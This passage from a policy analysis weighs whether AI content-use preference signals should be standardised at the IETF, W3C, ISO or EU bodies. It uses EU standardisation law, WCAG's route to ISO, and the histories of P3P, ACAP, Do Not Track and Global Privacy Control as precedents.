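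| WCAG 2.2 (W3C) | First public draft, February 2020 | 5 October 2023 | 3 years 7 months |
| The same text at ISO | Draft registered, 10 December 2024 | 23 September 2025 | 9 months |

ISO was fast because W3C had already written the standard. Counting from the first public draft, the ISO edition took more than five and a half years. The IETF took three years to standardize robots.txt, which is slow for documenting something crawlers had done since 1994, and a new protocol could take longer.

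European standards are no quicker. The Commission estimates that they take six years on average and hopes to cut that to four, according to EUbusiness's *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). A dispute over what counts as search would probably take as long in any of these organisations, since the same companies and publishers would take part.

### What EU law recognises

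The legal argument for a formal body rests on *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, which defines a "standard" as a specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted. The Regulation lists three international bodies, ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and an annex lists three European ones, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. W3C and the IETF are on neither list, so under the Regulation RFC 9309 is an "ICT technical specification", although engineers call it a standard.

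The Commission can give such a specification a limited official status by "identifying" it. Among other conditions, the specification must not conflict with European standards and must have market acceptance, which working products from different vendors can demonstrate. Public authorities may then refer to it when they buy technology. If the Commission identified an AI preference signal, a ministry buying a chatbot could ask bidders to show that they follow it. Companies that don't sell to governments would be unaffected. Because the signal must already have market acceptance, identification can only confirm existing adoption.

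The process has also been slow at times. In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2014), six specifications, including W3C's XML format and the IETF's IPv6, went from expert evaluation to approval in under six months. A later batch of 27 IETF specifications took almost 20 months, from expert evaluation on 11 June 2015 to the Commission's adoption of the decision on 31 January 2017, according to Lexaris, which reproduces the decision. The IAB complains that the decision lists broad technologies without citing individual RFCs, so a buyer can't tell which documents it covers. It wants authorities to be able to use IETF standards without this approval.

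In the EU, harmonised standards, which CEN, CENELEC or ETSI write at the Commission's request, have the strongest legal effect. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model provider who follows a harmonised standard meets the duties it covers. An ISO standard gains that effect only if one of the European bodies adopts it and the Commission publishes a reference to it, so a Commission request matters more than ISO's approval to a policy maker who wants this presumption.

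Policy makers can name an IETF document directly, as the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers does with RFC 9309. The Code also covers later versions of robots.txt that the IETF shows to be workable. Illyes and Thomson's attachment draft would update RFC 9309, so it has a fair claim to be covered too. The separate vocabulary draft has a weaker claim. The Code's other automatic route is for protocols adopted by international or European standardisation organisations. If that phrase has the same meaning as in the 2012 Regulation, it excludes both the IETF and W3C. This possible exclusion is the best legal reason to seek approval from a formal standards body such as ISO.

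This may not last, because on 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for the Regulation (*EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Under the proposal, the Commission could send requests to standards organisations beyond the three European ones, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis by the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ. It could also make wider use of outside specifications. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) argues that the present rules have adapted poorly to fast-moving technology, especially software. During the earlier consultation, the industry association ECIS (2025) asked for partnerships with W3C and the IETF.

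The IAB says the IETF doesn't want to become a European standardisation organisation, but is open to work relevant to EU regulation. The proposal still has to pass the European Parliament and the Council, so anyone drafting a rule in 2026 has to work with the existing lists.

### How W3C's accessibility guidelines became an ISO standard

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) set out how to make pages usable for people with disabilities, for example by giving images text descriptions. They are the best-known case of a W3C text that later received an ISO number, and the route has four steps:

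1. W3C finishes a Recommendation, its name for an approved standard.
2. W3C submits the text to JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology, as a Publicly Available Specification. JTC 1 takes these only from organisations it has approved in advance.
3. JTC 1 registers the text as a draft international standard, and national bodies vote on it.
4. ISO and IEC publish it under their own number.

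W3C published version 2.0 of its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) in December 2008, and it became ISO/IEC 40500:2012 almost four years later. Version 2.2 became ISO/IEC 40500:2025, which is free to download (W3C, *WCAG 2.2 Approved as an ISO Standard*, 2025). According to *W3C Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.2 approved as ISO/IEC international standard* (van der Hiel, 2025), the main benefit of ISO approval is that more countries can formally adopt the guidelines.

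ISO approval helps a standard in some countries, because their legislation prefers or requires international standards. But other governments have used version 2.1 of W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which never became an ISO standard. European accessibility law applies it through a European standard, EN 301 549, and the US Department of Justice adopted it in a 2024 rule for state and local government websites. These governments cited WCAG because it was stable, testable and already in use.

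An ISO copy also has to be maintained separately. By 14 February 2026, less than five months after publication, the ISO/IEC entry for the new edition had the status "to be revised", and ISO (2025) lists another draft in progress. Until the revision is published, a law that cites the ISO number may refer to a different text from the one developers read on W3C's site. The differences are small for accessibility, but in an AI vocabulary a few changed words could decide whether a publisher's refusal covers spam filters.

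TDMRep cannot currently take this route because it is only a community group report. A W3C working group would first have to adopt it, obtain patent commitments, show that it has been implemented and put it through member review. The IETF does not usually send its documents to ISO, though some ISO standards refer to RFCs.

### Four earlier signals

Several groups have tried before to attach machine-readable preferences to web traffic. Three of the four signals below concern people's privacy. In two of those three, the reader's browser states the preference and the site has to respect it, the reverse of a publisher stating its terms to crawlers.

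| Signal | Host | Mechanism | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3P, 2002 | W3C | A site describes its data practices in a file and in a short header, and the browser compares them with the reader's settings | W3C declared it obsolete in 2018 |
| ACAP, 2007 | Publishers' associations | Extra robots.txt lines for indexing, excerpts and other uses | Publishers' work moved to IPTC in 2011 |
| Do Not Track, 2011 | W3C | The browser sends "DNT: 1" with each request | W3C closed the group in January 2019 |
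| Global Privacy Control, 2020 | A coalition, later W3C | The browser sends "Sec-GPC: 1" with each request | In use |

**P3P**, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, completed the full W3C process. It spread because Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6 by default blocked certain third-party cookies unless they came with an acceptable short P3P header. Sites therefore had a strong reason to send the header but almost no reason to make it accurate. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University checked the headers of 33,139 sites and found errors on 11,176. Google's header contained a sentence stating in English that it was not a P3P policy, and Internet Explorer accepted the cookies because it skipped codes it did not recognise. Other browser makers showed little interest, and Microsoft eventually dropped support.

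P3P had a respected host, a precise vocabulary and the support of a major browser, but it failed because websites benefited from making false statements and were rarely punished for them. AI signals face a similar risk if a company gains by declaring a harmless purpose, such as search, and nobody checks the claim.

A formal host would not have fixed the problems that made ACAP fail. Hundreds of publishers added its lines to their robots.txt files, but the large search engines declined to read them. The search engines could already index the pages, and no law required them to follow the lines. A newspaper that blocked them to pressure them would have lost the readers who came through search.

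Do Not Track started with far more support. The US Federal Trade Commission endorsed the idea in 2010, browsers added the setting, and in 2012 the online advertising industry promised at the White House to honour it. A W3C working group then spent years arguing over what "tracking" meant and whether a site could still count visitors or measure its advertisements. When Microsoft switched the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, advertisers said it no longer reflected users' choices and that they would ignore it. The main advertising alliance left the group in 2013. Most sites did nothing with the signal, and W3C ended the work, citing a lack of adoption.

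The dispute over defaults could easily recur with AI signals. In Lawenda's crawl, a single shop platform's template accounts for most refusals in two countries. An AI company could argue, as advertisers did, that these refusals express the platform's view and not the shop owner's.

California's Do Not Track law shows how much a rule's wording matters. Since 2014 it has required sites to disclose how they respond to the signal but not to honour it, so a site can comply by stating that it ignores the signal.

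**Global Privacy Control** (GPC) works almost the same way as Do Not Track, by sending one short header with one value, but it has survived. A coalition of browser makers, publishers and privacy groups launched it in 2020 without a standards body's approval. California's privacy rules already required businesses to treat such a signal as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claims, including that it had ignored GPC. About a dozen US states now require companies to honour such signals, and from January 2027 California will require browsers to offer one.

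GPC also avoided the argument over how to define "tracking" that ruined Do Not Track. State laws already defined selling and sharing personal data, and the GPC header invokes the right to opt out of them. GPC therefore had legal force and a ready-made meaning, both of which Do Not Track lacked, and no one can say for certain how much each contributed to the different outcomes. California's rules cover any signal in a format that businesses commonly use and recognise, without naming an official standard. W3C took GPC up as formal work after the first enforcement case.

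Robots.txt is the remaining precedent. For 28 years no standards body or law backed it, but search engines mostly followed it because they wanted sites to keep letting them in. Incentives worked against P3P and ACAP, and for GPC the law changed them. The choice of standards body did not decide any of these cases, though W3C's consensus process probably slowed the end of Do Not Track.

### Testing the case for an official stamp

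The argument for ISO or a full W3C standard depends on several premises:

- Policy makers need a document from a formal body before they can cite a signal.
- A formal body would produce a more representative text.
- Official status would lead more companies to obey.
- A formal body would settle the disputed definitions.

Any EU rule that relies on the lists in the 2012 Regulation needs a citable document from a formally recognised standards body, as do countries that build their laws on international standards. Copyright law itself does not require one, since Article 4 of the directive asks for a reservation in an appropriate form and does not mention standards bodies. Nor do rules that name an RFC or, like California's, describe a signal by its function. If a rule describes the function, companies can dispute which signals qualify. Naming one document avoids that dispute but may tie the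 rule to an old version.

ISO would give governments and national industries more weight, which might suit countries whose publishers rarely attend IETF meetings, but individual creators would have less direct access than they have now. A W3C working group would fall between the IETF and ISO on representation, though small publishers would have to pay dues or wait for an invitation. Critics can fairly complain that most participants in the room at the IETF group's Toronto meeting were American, but moving the work to ISO would create a different imbalance.

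Official status helps get a standard obeyed only where a law or a contract attaches consequences to it, as the AI Act does with harmonised standards. P3P was a full W3C Recommendation, and sites still filled it with false statements. W3C's name has not done much for the adoption of TDMRep either. In Lawenda's data, robots.txt rules for named crawlers and Cloudflare's Content Signals were the main mechanism in more than 93% of refusals in every group of sites, while TDMRep was the main one in at most 1.73%. TDMRep is a community group report, though, and its supporters can reply that it is not a fair test of what a full standard would do.

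ISO has an advantage in settling definitions because it can vote. A two-thirds majority could adopt a definition of grounding over the objections of a few countries. But national delegations include employees of the companies that would have to follow the standard, and a company that loses the vote is free not to implement the result. A standard adopted without these companies' agreement would be quicker to publish but easier to ignore, unless a regulator backed it.

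### Keeping the work together or dividing it

Keeping the work at the IETF has practical advantages. The IETF already maintains robots.txt and HTTP, which carries most of the signals, and its texts are free. Engineers from the AI companies and advocates for publishers already take part. The main objection is that the work might never finish. Both of its deadlines have passed, and no IETF rule forces a decision on grounding.

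Leaving the matter to the companies would be faster. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to honour the training token, agreed on it without waiting for a working group. But they apply it differently, and each can change its terms alone, as Microsoft is doing with the old page tags. Publishers and smaller AI developers have no say in those changes. An agreement among the largest buyers of content on how to treat sellers also invites attention from competition authorities. An open standards process reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

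Dividing the work looks like the most promising option. Following Keller's idea of shared terms in separate formats, one body would define the terms and others would adopt them. The IETF group's charter, as reproduced in StandICT.eu's *IETF AI Preferences Working Group*, already allows this because it calls for a vocabulary independent of how preferences are attached. IPTC could use the same terms in photographs, JPEG Trust in signed image files, and TDMRep in its policies. ISO would then work on file formats and identifiers for works, which are its strengths here.

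The formats could end up with incompatible terms. IPTC's field has a value that prohibits all AI training, but the IETF's "train-ai" covers only generative models, so a converter would have to drop part of the refusal or invent a term. The IETF draft requires a mapping for each format, which would need a rule for such values and an update whenever the vocabulary changed. ODRL, RSL and Content Signals already have their own terms, and their owners would need a reason to give them up.

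Laws could then cite the shared definitions without choosing a format. If a legislator needed an ISO number, a later ISO standard could refer to a dated version of the finished IETF text. That would take some months but would not reopen the dispute over what the words mean.

The definition of training is already in use, though no one has approved it. Kelley's token borrows the working group's draft wording, and Microsoft plans to act on the token from 1 February 2027. If the group changes the definition after that, companies that implemented the draft wording will have to choose between it and the text the IETF publishes, and sites that adopted the token early will not know which definition they agreed to.
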